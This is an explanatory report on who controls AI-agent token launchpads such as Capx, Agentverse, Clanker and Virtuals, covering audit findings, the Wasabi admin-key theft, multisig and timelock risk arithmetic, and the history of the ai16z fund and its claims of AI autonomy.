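Capx is a Layer 2 network, a blockchain that relies on Ethereum for settlement, meant for people who build and sell AI applications. The Capx team can create a tradable token for each agent. OpenZeppelin's *Capx AI EVM Contracts Audit* (2025), conducted between 15 and 22 October 2025, covers the three source files that create these tokens.

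A factory contract creates each token as a minimal proxy, which nobody can upgrade. The factory also records an owner for the token during setup. OpenZeppelin found no function in the token contract that only the owner can call, and its report lists the role as having "No current permissioned capabilities." In many other token contracts, an owner can mint, pause or tax.

The unused role was the only issue the auditors rated above a note. They suggested leaving out the ownership module and list the issue as resolved. A token deployed from the corrected code may therefore have no owner field. In that case, calling `owner()` would produce an error rather than the zero address that a renounced contract returns.

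The report also contains indirect evidence that anyone is very unlikely to be able to freeze a token that matches the audited code. A note recommending a cheaper format for error messages lists the checks that produce them. For token transfers, these checks require valid sender and recipient addresses and a large enough balance. The list includes no pause switch or blacklist. OpenZeppelin also names only two privileged roles in the codebase, the token's owner and the factory's owner.

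The factory mints the token's entire supply to the owner at setup. Nobody can create more later, but the owner can sell any amount at any time, because the audited files contain no sale contract, lock-up or release schedule. Whoever calls `createAgent()`, the factory function that launches a token, sets the owner's address and so decides who gets the supply. The owner could be a developer, the Capx team or another contract that sells the tokens under fixed rules. A buyer would have to check who the owner is for each token.

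### What the auditors take on trust

Only the factory's owner can call `createAgent()`, so a developer has to get the owner to create a token, although the report's overview describes an architecture in which any developer or user can create one. OpenZeppelin also found that the factory's list of agents by "creator" recorded each agent under the address named as the token's owner, not the account that launched it. Anyone reading the list could have concluded that developers were launching their own tokens. Capx resolved this issue too.

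The factory's owner can also upgrade the factory. An upgrade can't change existing clones, but it could change later ones, for example by adding a pause function or removing the current cap on supply.

OpenZeppelin describes these powers under the heading "Security Model and Trust Assumptions". Auditors mostly look for ways an outsider could make a contract misbehave. They also have to make assumptions about insiders, because an administrator who can replace the code can undo any guarantee the auditors give about it. A section on trust assumptions names those insiders and their powers, so it is often more useful than the list of bugs to someone who wants to know who can intervene in a project.

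According to the Capx report, only the factory's owner has any powers, so the owner is the only party the auditors need to trust. They don't explicitly call the owner trustworthy, and they don't identify it, so it could be one person with one key or a multisig behind a timelock. The audit describes a particular version of the source code, so the live factory's permissions remain unconfirmed. It also doesn't cover the Capx network, whose operators may have other powers, such as deciding which transactions to include.

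In *Centralization risk*, a finding from an audit of a memecoin launcher, Zellic describes a much more powerful owner, who could drain all the liquidity in the contract with two functions, `recoverToken` and `recoverETH`. The owner could also change the fees and who received them, and could upgrade the contract. Zellic advised the developers to document these powers for users and to require several signatures. OpenZeppelin describes no function through which Capx's factory would hold buyers' money, so its owner has no comparable funds to drain.

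### The multisig behind Agentverse

The AI company Fetch.ai runs Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, and a connected launchpad sells tokens for them on a bonding curve. The security firm Softstack, hired by Fetch.ai, audited the launchpad's contracts in 2025 and published a summary. It also issued a press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy published as *Softstack Completes Smart‑Contract Audit of Fetch AI’s Agentverse Launchpad, and Eliminates Risks* (2025). Neither document lists privileged roles or trust assumptions, so any information about control has to come from the findings they report.

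According to the press release, the scope covered token creation, sales on the bonding curve, automatic listing on an exchange and "multisig governance". Softstack combined a line-by-line reading with automated tests and simulated attacks, and reported four issues:

| Severity | Issue | Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Malleable signatures in the multisig | Unauthorised changes to parameters | Fixed |
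| Medium | Arbitrary divisor in the price formula | Manipulation of the curve's price | Divisor turned into a parameter and documented |
| Low | Fixed liquidity target | Inflexible economic model | Acknowledged and left in place |
| Low | Unlimited permission for a router to spend tokens | Loss of tokens if an attacker took over the router | Replaced by exact, time-limited permissions |

The high-severity finding is the most informative because it shows that the multisig could change the launchpad's parameters. A signature on Ethereum-style chains consists mainly of two numbers, r and s. If (r, s) is valid for a message, so is (r, n − s), where n is a constant of the signature scheme. Anyone can calculate the second version without the private key. A contract that prevents reuse by recording used signatures would therefore accept the altered version as new.

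Suppose the signers once approved a higher launch fee and later lowered it. An outsider could copy the old approval from the public ledger, alter the signatures and resubmit it to restore the higher fee. Softstack's summary doesn't show whether the flaw worked exactly this way. Fetch.ai fixed it by adopting OpenZeppelin's signature-checking code, which accepts only one of the two versions of a signature, and by adding to each approval a number that the contract accepts only once. The fix didn't change the signers' own powers.

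The medium-severity fix may have given the multisig signers a new power, because it replaced a hardcoded number with a parameter. Buyers can rely on the value if the developers set it once at deployment, but if the multisig can change it later, the signers have some influence over prices on the curve. It's unclear from the published summaries which is the case.

The fixed liquidity target protects buyers because a team cannot change the point at which its token reaches the open market, though Softstack treated it as a weakness. According to the press release, Fetch.ai fixed all four issues, but Softstack's summary marks the liquidity target issue as acknowledged.

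The getting-started guide for AgentLaunch, Fetch.ai's toolkit for launching agent tokens, gives the launch fee as 120 FET, the company's currency. The guide lists this fee under the heading "Contract constants (immutable)" but notes that multisig governance can change it. The same list includes a 2 percent trading fee without such a note. Since the heading is wrong about the launch fee, it is poor evidence that the trading fee is permanent.

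The whole trading fee goes to Fetch.ai's protocol treasury, and creators get no share. This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the tokens let agents fund themselves. An agent would need another source of money, such as charging for its services or holding some of its own token.

Once a token has raised 30,000 FET, the contracts automatically open a pool for it on PancakeSwap, an exchange on BNB Chain that works like Uniswap. According to BNB Chain's directory, the contracts then burn the pool tokens, which a depositor would need to withdraw liquidity. Invezz's *Fetch.ai launches platform that gives AI agents their own economy* (2026), a Fetch.ai press release, presents this as a technical guarantee that neither the company nor the creator can remove the liquidity. The guarantee is strong if the contracts work as described, but it applies only from graduation. Before then,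 the curve holds buyers' FET, and the public material doesn't show whether the multisig can access it.

Even less is known about who can replace the code. Softstack praises the launchpad's "rigorous governance and upgrade patterns", which suggests that some contracts are upgradeable but doesn't show which ones or who can upgrade them. It is also unclear how much of the audited code is in use today. Fetch.ai announced its launch on BNB Chain in May 2026, a year after the audit, and the directory names Softstack as auditor without giving a version or date.

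### Who signs when an agent launches a token

The same announcement describes token creation and wallet signing as fully automatic and adds, "No human needs to be in the loop."

Fetch.ai's earlier instructions describe a different process. In the toolkit, an agent sends its name and description to the platform. The platform creates a database record with the status "pending_deployment" and returns a link. A person then opens the link, connects a wallet, approves the 120 FET and signs the transaction that creates the token. According to AgentLaunch, the steps are split this way because agents never hold private keys. Fetch.ai's *Tutorial* for the toolkit describes deployment as "the only step that requires a human with a wallet".

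The company may have automated this step before the May announcement. The tutorial already lists tools that buy and sell tokens on the blockchain, and some of its agent templates can send and receive FET, so somebody had connected the software to wallets. But even if a program signs without human approval, a person may have supplied its key and may be able to copy it.

### Clanker's fixed tokens and changeable terms

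Clanker launches tokens of all kinds, including many for AI agents. Clawnch, a service that agents use to launch tokens, sends every launch through Clanker's factory, according to Base's developer documentation. A sample reply in that documentation, which includes an entry from late May 2026, shows a total of 140,830 launches.

Clanker's *v4* documentation page lists three core contracts that nobody can upgrade: the factory, the token and a contract that holds trading fees until their recipients claim them. Everything else is a module. Some modules lock up a token's liquidity, some serve as the hook for its Uniswap pool, and others handle airdrops or the first moments of trading.

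Anyone can launch a token by calling the factory's `deployToken()` function, as Clanker's *Deployment Config* explains. But the launch can only use modules that the Clanker team has put on the factory's allowlist. The team can give later creators more options by approving new modules. If it can also remove modules, which would be usual for such a list, it could stop all new launches. Neither change should affect a token that already trades, because a Uniswap v4 pool keeps the hook address it was created with.

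The token has its own administrator, typically its creator. According to the release notes for an earlier version of Clanker, this administrator can edit the token's metadata, such as links to websites and social media profiles. A separate field, which can refer to the post that prompted the launch, is permanent. The Clanker token reference also lists a `verify()` function that the administrator can call. Judging by its name, the function appears to mark the token as authentic rather than give the administrator power over anyone's balance.

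Clanker's documentation describes no way to increase a token's supply at will. The factory can create a copy of the token on a related chain, but the copy starts with no supply, and holders have to move their tokens over through a bridge. The bridge presumably has to be able to mint tokens on the new chain, as Base's bridge does for VIRTUAL.

A creator can name up to seven recipients for the trading fees. According to Clanker's v4 announcement, each recipient is paired with an administrator address that can replace it. If an agent receives these fees to pay for its computing, whoever controls the administrator address could redirect that income without changing the token or using the agent's wallet.

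Airdrops can also change after launch. In one version of the airdrop module, an administrator can replace the Merkle root, a single hash representing the full list of recipients and amounts. Up to 90 percent of a token's supply can go to modules of this general type, according to Clanker's deployment guide. A buyer who has checked that the supply is fixed should also check whether anyone can still change who gets a large part of it.

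Clanker has changed the terms of tokens that were already trading. Clanker (2025) told creators that new fees would apply from 13 November 2025 to tokens launched with version 3.1 or earlier. Those versions had taken up to 0.6 percent of trades, partly in the project's own token, while v4 took 0.2 percent and only in WETH, a tokenised form of Ethereum's currency. The update was meant to narrow the gap, so it probably favoured the projects. Most creators didn't have to do anything, but those who had handed fee administration to a smart contract might have had to make changes. BNKR, the token of the trading agent Bankr, was among the early tokens covered.

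### Whether anyone can stop a Clanker token from trading

The only trading stop in Clanker's documentation is a launch module that automatically prevents trading for the first two blocks after a pool opens, about four seconds on Base, so that bots cannot buy ahead of everyone else. Another module charges a fee that can start as high as 80 percent and must fall to its normal level within two minutes. This fee could discourage almost all trading while it lasts, but the creator chooses it at launch.

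The documentation mentions no pause function for the factory's owner or a token's administrator. The live contracts could still contain powers that the documentation leaves out, and their permissions remain unconfirmed.

The hook is the most important component to check because it can make a trade fail. Clanker lists only the three core contracts as non-upgradeable and says it can swap out and upgrade the other components "as needed". This may only mean that new tokens get new modules. But if a live hook is behind a proxy, or has a privileged setting that blocks trades, whoever controls it could stop trading in every pool that uses it.

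Even then, holders could send their tokens to each other and open a pool elsewhere. The new pool would have little liquidity at first, because the original liquidity would still be in the blocked pool. Older Clanker tokens don't have this weakness, because Clanker's version 3.1 used Uniswap v3, whose pools have no hooks.

### Adding a sales charge after launch

Suppose a team on each platform decides, six months after launch, to take 5 percent of every sale. On Virtuals, the audited token code already has a function for setting such a tax.

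| Platform | Could the team add the charge? | What a buyer would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Capx | No, if the token matches the audited code | That the token is a clone of that code |
| Agentverse | Unknown, although a multisig can change at least the launch fee | Whether the token or curve is upgradeable, and which fees the multisig can set |
| Clanker v4 | Not through the token's code, but possibly through the pool's hook | Whether the hook is upgradeable or lets anyone raise its fee |

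A Capx team that wanted the charge would have to issue a new token and persuade holders to swap their old ones for it. It could also set up a pool with a higher fee, but traders could use a cheaper one. On Agentverse, a fee built into the bonding curve would stop applying once people trade on PancakeSwap, so a later charge would need support in the token's own code. Token creators on Clanker choose between a fixed fee and one that varies with the market. Older tokens were later changed, which is a reason to check whether the platform can still change a "fixed" fee.

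Capx is the clearest case, partly because its token does so little. It has no tax, built-in market or voting system, so there are few terms for anyone to change. Buyers have less information about Agentverse than about Capx, whose auditor published its list of roles. That should not count against Fetch.ai's contracts themselves, since their full permissions could turn out to be narrow.

### The agent behind an unalterable token

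Holders can't tell who runs an agent from the fact that nobody can alter its token. The Capx files create and transfer tokens, but no function in them starts, stops or instructs a program. A Clanker token's main connection to an agent is its name and metadata. Its administrator could change the website link to advertise a different agent, while holders kept the same token.

According to Invezz, every token on Fetch.ai's launchpad represents a verified agent on Agentverse, which makes it "structurally impossible" to launch a token with nothing behind it. That check applies at launch. The `stop_agent` command in Fetch.ai's *AgentLaunch Toolkit* halts a running agent on Agentverse. It requires an Agentverse API key, but not the consent of token holders or the launchpad's multisig.

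Fetch.ai also has rights over hosted agents. Its *Terms of Service* (2025), which cover Agentverse, allow the company to monitor and edit all content that users provide, including code. The company can also close the account of a user who gave false information or infringed a copyright. These rights are contractual, and the terms don't show how often Fetch.ai uses them. If it edited or removed an agent's program, the agent's token would still trade on PancakeSwap, and its liquidity would stay permanently in the pool.

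## When an admin key repairs a project and when it empties one

Nobody can change the code of a Capx or Clanker token, even to correct a fault. Teams that keep an admin key can repair their contracts after launch, but anyone who steals the key gets the same powers. Virtuals repaired a flaw in its launch code in January 2025. In April 2026 a thief used a stolen key to empty the vaults of Wasabi, a trading platform connected to Virtuals.

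### A flaw that could block new Virtuals tokens

When an agent token graduates from the bonding curve, Virtuals' factory creates the token's contract and opens a trading pool for it on Uniswap. Jinu, a pseudonymous security researcher, noticed that an outsider could prevent the launch by opening the pool first. CryptoNewz gives the fullest account of how this worked.

The address of a new clone depends on the factory's own address and on a counter called the nonce, which rises each time the factory creates a contract. Both are public, so anyone could calculate the next token's address before the token existed. Uniswap lets people open a pool for an address that has no contract yet, but it rejects a second pool for the same two tokens. Virtuals' token code requested a pool during setup without checking whether one was already there. An attacker could therefore:

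1. read the factory's nonce and calculate the next token's address;
2. open an empty pool for that address and VIRTUAL;
3. wait for the next token to graduate, when Uniswap would reject the factory's request and the whole launch would fail.

A failed transaction also returns the nonce to its old value, so the next attempt would produce the same address and fail again. By creating one empty pool, an attacker could probably have stopped every launch through that factory for little more than a transaction fee. Jinu demonstrated the attack on Tenderly, a service for simulating transactions. The attacker would not have gained anyone's money, and tokens already trading on Uniswap were safe.

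### From the private report to the patch

According to CryptoNewz, Jinu discovered the flaw on 3 December 2024 and promptly reported it to Virtuals. The team replied that it had no bug bounty and closed the Discord channel Jinu had created for the report. The Bit Times' *This AI crypto is crashing after ignoring a reported security vulnerability* (2025), a repost of an article by the news site Finbold, quotes another researcher, 33Audits. He said that he and "a few others" had tried to report the same flaw, and that Virtuals had thrown them out of its Discord and Telegram groups.

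Jinu described the flaw publicly on X on 3 January 2025. Lim's *Virtuals Protocol Patches Bug Flagged By Security Researcher* reports that Virtuals announced a fix about an hour later. "A patch has been pushed," the company wrote in a post that BitNotícias reproduces. Jinu confirmed the fix, and Virtuals apologised for the miscommunication and promised to consider a reward.

Only CryptoNewz dates the discovery to December, so the month-long delay is less certain than the quick repair. The contracts did not cause the delay. Virtuals had the means to fix the flaw but did not act on the private report, and then left its factory exposed for about an hour after the flaw became public.

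### Whether the patch needed an upgrade power

Jinu recommended that the token code check whether a pool already exists and, if so, skip creating one. This required a new contract, which Virtuals published on BaseScan and GitHub. The Bit Times also mentions a new contract address that Jinu shared.

Deploying that contract could not have been enough, because the factory would have continued to copy the old code. In the factory code that PeckShield audited in 2024, the default admin can call `setImplementations` to choose what the factory copies. This would explain the quick fix, although no published account identifies the transaction that switched to the new code. Virtuals could instead have upgraded the factory, if it was behind a proxy, or deployed another factory and given it permission to register agents. Immunefi still listed a contract called Agent Factory V3 in Virtuals' bounty programme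 in July 2025, so the team had not abandoned that version.

The patch therefore needed a new contract and, almost certainly, an admin to connect it, but no power over existing tokens, which already had their pools.

A reader could test this by comparing tokens from the same factory created before and after 3 January. Each clone contains the address of the code it copies, and BaseScan displays that address on the token's page. It does this for AIBRK, for example, whose contract is called AgentToken but which may come from another launchpad. If Virtuals used `setImplementations`, the later tokens should point to a different address from the earlier ones.

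This repair only justifies keeping the power to choose the code of future tokens. A team could keep that power and still give up the power to change existing contracts. Other faults are harder to isolate. For example, the flaw in the agent NFT contract that let anyone add a validator also affected payments. According to the Code4rena report, an outsider could register the same validator twice, causing the reward contract to count some leftover rewards more than once. If the governance account withdrew the inflated amount, too little would remain for the validators, and their claims would fail until somebody covered the shortfall.

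New token code wouldn't fix that, because the NFT contract holds every agent's records. Virtuals would have to upgrade the contract or move the agents to another one. An upgrade power would be most useful for repairs in this contract, but a thief could also do the most damage with it there, because control of the agents' wallets depends on who owns their NFTs.

### How one key emptied Wasabi's vaults

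Wasabi Protocol offers perpetual futures, leveraged bets on a token's price with no expiry date. Vaults hold the tokens that back these bets. Virtuals had connected to Wasabi so that more than 50 trading agents could place them, according to Rekt's *Wasabi Protocol* (2026), an anonymous account on a site that covers crypto thefts.

The account wasabideployer.eth had been Wasabi's only administrator since the platform began. Hypernative's *When the Deployer Key Is the Only Admin* (2026) explains that this account could appoint other admins, redirect the money in the vaults and replace the code of every upgradeable contract. Hypernative sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in showing that an alarm would have helped, but its reconstruction of the theft is detailed.

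ChainCatcher's *Wasabi Protocol updates on the progress of security incident handling* (2026) gives Wasabi's explanation of how the thief reached the key through the company's ordinary servers. A public server used for analysis exposed a heap dump, a copy of a running program's memory, without proper password protection. The thief found credentials for another server in the dump and eventually gained control of the key.

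At 07:48 UTC on 30 April 2026, according to Hypernative, the thief used the deployer account to give their own contract admin rights. By 07:50 that contract had emptied eight vaults on Ethereum in one transaction, taking about $2 million. The thief emptied the vaults on Base three minutes later, and a separate trading pool on Ethereum was empty by 08:00.

According to Hypernative, the thief used two methods. The vaults had a function that let an admin place deposits in an outside investment strategy. It accepted any address, so the thief sent the money to a fake strategy. For the pools, the thief used the admin's upgrade power to install code that paid out everything they held.

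Blockaid, a security company that detected the theft in progress, gave a slightly different early account. Its post, which appears in Cryptonewz's *Wasabi Protocol drained of $4.5 million in apparent admin key compromise* (2026), describes upgrades to the vaults as well as the pool. If Hypernative's version is right, delaying upgrades would have protected the pools but not the vaults, so Wasabi would also have needed to restrict where an admin could send deposits.

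An auditor can report that one key controls everything, as PeckShield did when it warned Virtuals about its admin account in 2024. Rekt therefore overstates the case when it argues that no audit would have caught the problem because the contracts worked exactly as written. But the security firm Trail of Bits writes in *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) that specialist blockchain auditors rarely raise the issue as a formal finding, and that audit contests discourage it. The firm cites an estimate by the analytics company Chainalysis that stolen keys accounted for 43.8 percent of the value that hackers took in 2024, about five times as much as any other verified type of attack.

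### How much Wasabi lost

Blockaid first estimated the loss from the Wasabi Protocol exploit at about $4.55 million, when it had confirmed thefts only on Ethereum and Base. An analyst known as Cos also estimated more than $4.5 million. MPost's *Wasabi Protocol Exploit Drains Over $5M Across Multiple Chains* reported that PeckShield put the loss above $5 million after adding thefts on Berachain and Blast. The audit firm QuillAudits gave the highest estimate, $5.9 million, for all four chains.

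On 9 May, Wasabi published its own total for the losses, about $5.7 million, of which $4.8 million was users' money and $900,000 came from the company's treasury. The $4.8 million is probably the best figure for what users lost, because Wasabi could separate their deposits from its own money. Rekt gives total user deposits as $8.5 million, so more than half had gone. By 9 May, Wasabi had not settled on a compensation plan, and the thief had already moved money from four of five known wallets through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from.

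### The missing safeguards and Virtuals' response

The deployer account had neither a multisig nor a timelock, so one key was enough to appoint a new admin immediately. The security firm Halborn notes that Wasabi's permission system supported delays, but the delay was set to zero. According to Rekt, the thief specified a delay of zero when making the new contract an admin. A delay that the caller can choose gives no protection against a stolen key, so the team has to impose the delay in advance and require the same wait to remove it.

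Wasabi confirmed the problem by 10:30 UTC, as Live Bitcoin News reported, more than two and a half hours after the first vaults were emptied. Before Wasabi issued a second statement, Virtuals suspended all margin deposits that relied on Wasabi. Virtuals also said its own systems were secure and warned users not to sign anything connected to Wasabi.

The suspension could keep more money out of the compromised contracts but could not recover what was already there. MPost lists a vault called sVIRTUAL among the compromised ones on Base, so people who had deposited VIRTUAL with Wasabi were exposed even though Virtuals' contracts were not. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Virtuals blocked the deposits through a contract or through its website and servers. Wasabi's key gave the thief no control over the agents' tokens or the programs that ran the agents.

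### What a multisig changes

Suppose that each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. A project with one key then has a 5 percent chance of losing control. With a three-of-five multisig, a thief needs at least three keys. If the thefts are independent, meaning that the loss of one key does not make the loss of another more likely, the chance is the sum of the chances of losing exactly three, four and five keys:

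`10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116`

This is about 0.12 percent, roughly 1/43 of the risk with a single key. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of possible groups of three and four keys.

The same method shows whether the signers can act in an emergency. If each is reachable within an hour with a probability of 0.8, at least three of the five are reachable about 94 percent of the time. A lone key holder would be reachable only 80 percent of the time, so the three-of-five wallet does better on both counts. Other thresholds give very different results:

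| Signatures needed out of five | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that enough signers are reachable within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 32.8% |

A multisig with permissive settings can therefore be worse than one key. If a Safe lists five owners but requires only one signature, a thief can use any of the five keys to take the funds. Modules can have a similar effect because they bypass the signers. If a single outside key controls a module on a three-of-five Safe, and that key also has a 5 percent chance of theft, the total risk rises from 0.12 percent to about 5.1 percent. A buyer who reads only the list of owners would miss both weaknesses.

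### Why five keys may fail together

The figure of 0.12 percent is correct only if each key is compromised independently, which is unlikely when one team holds them all. Its members may use the same password manager, install the same infected software or keep backups on the same server. If all five keys are in one place and a thief has a 5 percent chance of getting in, the multisig has the same 5 percent chance of failing as a single key.

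Even a small shared risk can outweigh every other risk in the calculation. Adding a 1 percent chance of one event that exposes all five keys raises the total risk to about 1.1 percent, nearly ten times the original figure. A multisig would have helped Wasabi only if the thief could not have reached the other keys from the same servers.

Estimates of whether signers can be reached have the same problem, because five colleagues in one time zone sleep at the same hours and an attacker can choose when to strike. Having signers in different countries and organisations makes both estimates more realistic, although a project may find it harder to get them to agree on a routine change.

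Thieves can also get valid signatures without stealing keys, by deceiving signers about what they are approving. Trail of Bits cites the Bybit, WazirX and Radiant Capital hacks as cases where attackers overcame a multisig. The firm's main objection to relying on a multisig alone is that a malicious transaction can take effect as soon as the last required signature is added.

### Delays and emergency stops

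A timelock protects users even if a thief controls enough keys to approve a change, provided somebody is watching. The delay gives users time to leave and lets a security team cancel the change if the contract gives the team that power. Trail of Bits attributes the theft at Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, partly to the fact that nobody monitored its one-day timelock.

The same wait also delays honest repairs. If Virtuals had needed two days to change the factory's token code, attackers could have blocked new launches for two days after Jinu's post. That would have been acceptable, since the flaw delayed launches but did not let anyone take money. At Wasabi, a two-day wait before a new admin could act would have given users time to withdraw. A delay would do much more harm if attackers were already draining a contract through a bug and only an upgrade could stop them.

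Trail of Bits therefore recommends separating the powers. Upgrades should need many signatures and a long delay, while routine settings can have a lower threshold and a shorter delay. Pausing should need few signatures and no delay, and another role should be able to cancel changes waiting in a timelock. In the table above, a one-of-five multisig can almost always respond within an hour, but there is a 22.6 percent chance that a thief gets one of its keys. Although that risk would be reckless for a key that can upgrade, it may be tolerable for one that can only pause, because the thief could freeze the project but not take its money.

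Token holders may still object to a pause that one person can trigger, since it traps them along with any attacker. An hour can also be too long. At Wasabi, the thief emptied the Ethereum pool less than 12 minutes after the first admin grant. Hypernative says its software flagged the thief's contract at 07:46, about three minutes before the first vault was emptied, and that an automatic pause could have prevented the loss. An automatic pause needs a program with permission to trigger it, which in practice means another key on an internet-connected computer. Trail of Bits also expects pausing to become less effective, because attackers increasingly submit transactions through private channels, where defenders cannot see them before they take effect.

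The most reliable protection against a stolen admin key is to have no admin powers. Trail of Bits names Uniswap and the lending system Liquity as projects that come close, because they have only very limited controls over fees or incentives. Their developers cannot fix a faulty contract, so they have to keep the code simple and test it thoroughly before launch. If they find a serious flaw afterwards, they can deploy a corrected version, but users have to move their own money into it.

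## The ai16z fund and the lawsuit over its claim of autonomy

Developers who cannot change a contract can still publish a replacement and ask people to move to it. The team behind ai16z, a token for an investment fund that it advertised as AI-managed, did this in November 2025 and set aside 40 percent of the new supply for purposes other than repaying the old holders. Five months later a buyer sued, alleging among other things that people had operated the AI by hand. The parties settled, and no court ruled on whether the project's claim of autonomy was false.

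### The launch in October 2024

Shaw Walters, a programmer in San Francisco, launched ai16z on 24 October 2024 on daos.fun, a Solana platform for investment funds. The name plays on a16z, the abbreviation for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A bot called "Marc AIndreessen", or AI Marc, was to manage the fund. It was modelled on the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, who had given Truth Terminal its bitcoin a few months earlier. The token sale raised 420.69 SOL, Solana's currency, according to *DAOs.fun*, Solana Compass' directory entry for the platform. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025) puts the sum at $75,000.

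Andreessen noticed the project and posted about it twice on X. Within three days of the launch the token's market value reached $96.6 million, then fell by almost half. The fund itself owned only about $1 million of assets, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). Most of that was a token for another of Walters's bots, Degen Spartan AI. A buyer at a market value of $50 million paid about $50 for each dollar in the fund. Buyers were mostly paying for something other than its holdings, such as the joke, the attention or the promised AI manager.

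The project's statements about that manager's autonomy varied. The launch announcement, ElizaOS's *Introducing ai16z* (2024), is signed by AI Marc as "Founding AI". It promises "a high degree of autonomy" in the early stages and presents full autonomy as a goal to reach in steps. An FAQ in the project's Discord channel claimed less, placing autonomous trading "in the near future" and saying that the team would minimise human intervention.

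*X Space 10-25-24* (2024), ai16z's notes on a live discussion, describes an aim for AI Marc to act on the blockchain himself, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf". According to the notes on another discussion two days later, ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), the agents were running on test servers and developers' own machines. The team planned to test the infrastructure first, then simulate trades with a virtual order book, and finally trade real assets. It also planned to move the agents into a trusted execution environment later, so that developers could no longer control them. *Marc AIndreeson*, a page from a copy of the project's documentation, states that there would be "No actual token custody or trades at first".

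The fund's public slogan left out these stages. Nelson (2024) reported for CoinDesk in November 2024 that ai16z billed itself as a venture fund completely managed by an AI agent. A buyer who saw only the slogan would have assumed that the AI was already trading, although the FAQ stated that it was not yet doing so.

### Who held the money and placed the trades

According to Solana Compass, the creator of a daos.fun fund controlled its capital through a smart wallet and traded on behalf of the investors. The platform approved creators based on their X accounts, so investors relied mainly on a person's reputation. If ai16z used the standard arrangement, Walters or whoever else managed the fund's daos.fun account controlled how its money was spent.

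The project, which later renamed itself ElizaOS, describes the arrangement differently on a page of its documentation. The page says daos.fun has "Multi-Signature Governance" that combines the creator's control with community voting, and that ElizaOS agents execute trades through the platform's contracts. It lists no signers. Solana Compass found no public audit of the platform's programs and could not check who can upgrade them. The permissions on the fund's actual wallet are therefore unconfirmed.

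If the agent had no custody in the first weeks and had yet to pass through a simulation phase, a person must have carried out any trade the fund made. AI Marc might still have chosen what to buy. Under the design, token holders would recommend investments and state how confident they were. The software would then calculate how much AI Marc would have made by following each tip, and raise or lower the level of trust assigned to the person who gave it. A failed tip would reduce that level more if the person had been confident than if they had been tentative. The size of a member's holdings also counted.

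Such a system can rank investments without access to money, because it needs only market prices. A person could then place the trades it recommended. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* would call that intelligence autonomy without execution autonomy. A marketing department could describe the arrangement as a fund managed by an AI, even though the person placing the trades can decline any of them or buy something else.

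*ai16z Tokenomics Discussions*, a collection of Discord chat summaries from December 2024, two months after launch, records the project's partners debating what to do with the treasury. They discussed whether to spread the money across major currencies and stablecoins, whether selling tokens donated by other projects would look bad, and whether to give a grant to a project called Aiko. These were brainstorming notes, and they mention an "autonomous investor" as a possible future source of money for developers. They don't show who signed transactions, but the partners evidently regarded the fund's strategy as theirs to decide.

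People controlled a second fund from the start. A buyer known as Elijah bought about 16 percent of all ai16z tokens for 80 SOL at the launch. He donated 11 percent of the supply to a fund for developers and creators, which held the tokens in a multisig, according to *ai16z Recap*, a summary of the first week. The recap lists the wallet's address but not its signers or how many signatures it requires.

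### A vote that nobody could hold

The supply of ai16z could grow, as with any Solana token that has a mint authority, and the price tracker Dexscreener displayed a warning about this. ElizaOS's *Why Mintability is a Strategic Advantage, Not a Risk* (2024) defended minting as a way for the fund to raise money for a promising project without selling its holdings. It also argued that no single person could mint at will, because only a vote of the DAO could approve new tokens.

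The recap also said that Walters could not mint tokens on his own, but that daos.fun was still building the interface for holders to vote to give up minting. Until it was ready, holders had no official way to hold this vote, which was supposed to protect them.

The mint authority was still in place nine months later, when a holder asked why in a Discord discussion on 19 July that ElizaOS (2025) summarized. A participant, DorianD, answered that if the contract required a vote to revoke the authority and no voting system existed, revoking it might be impossible. DorianD also indicated that the contracts were not open source. Another participant replied that many successful tokens were mintable and that ai16z had reached a value of $2.4 billion with the same structure.

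DorianD's reasoning applies to minting too. If the code required a vote, nobody could have minted tokens either, so the lack of a voting system would have accidentally protected holders. Holders could not check this because they had no published source code. The mint authority may have been an address controlled by daos.fun's program. If so, anyone who could upgrade that program could also have changed the conditions for minting. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone minted extra ai16z.

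Even a working vote might have reflected the wishes of only a few people. With his original 16 percent, Elijah alone would have had about a third of the votes needed for a majority of the whole supply, and a larger share of the votes needed to win if many holders did not vote.

### From a $2.5 billion peak to a new name

The token peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025. COIN360 put its market value at the time at nearly $2.4 billion, while the later lawsuit put it at more than $2.6 billion, according to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. The token had fallen 39 percent within eight days and 92 percent by March.

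Andreessen Horowitz had asked the project to change its name. Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto arm, said on a podcast on 28 January that the firm had no connection with ai16z and that the name caused confusion. Walters renamed the project ElizaOS after Eliza, its open-source software for building agents. The token kept its old name for the time being.

Outside companies could also interrupt the project. By July 2025, X had suspended the accounts of both Eliza and Walters, and Walters's colleagues could only negotiate to get them back. In August, Walters's company, Eliza Labs, sued X, alleging that X had obtained technical information from Eliza Labs and then launched copycat products.

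### The migration to elizaOS

Eliza Labs announced in September 2025 that a new token, elizaOS, would replace ai16z at a rate of six for one. ai16z was then trading at around $0.094, about 96 percent below its peak. Walters said the project had outgrown its experimental roots, and the new token would work on several blockchains. ElizaOS (2025) reported in a newsletter that the migration portal had opened on 6 November and would close on 4 February 2026.

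The new token had a total supply of 11 billion. The old supply of 1.1 billion converted into 6.6 billion new tokens, which left 4.4 billion for other purposes. ElizaOS published the percentages on its migration site and the release terms in its documentation (ElizaOS, 2025).

| Recipient | Share | Tokens | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of ai16z | 60% | 6.6 billion | On migration |
| Private investors | 15% | 1.65 billion | From a locked multisig, after at least 12 months |
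| Team and contributors | 10% | 1.1 billion | Over 24 months, after a 12-month wait |
| Liquidity and exchange listings | 5.5% | About 0.6 billion | At the start |
| Foundation | 4.5% | About 0.5 billion | Over 24 months |
| Ecosystem | 2.5% | 0.275 billion | Over 9 months, after a 3-month wait |
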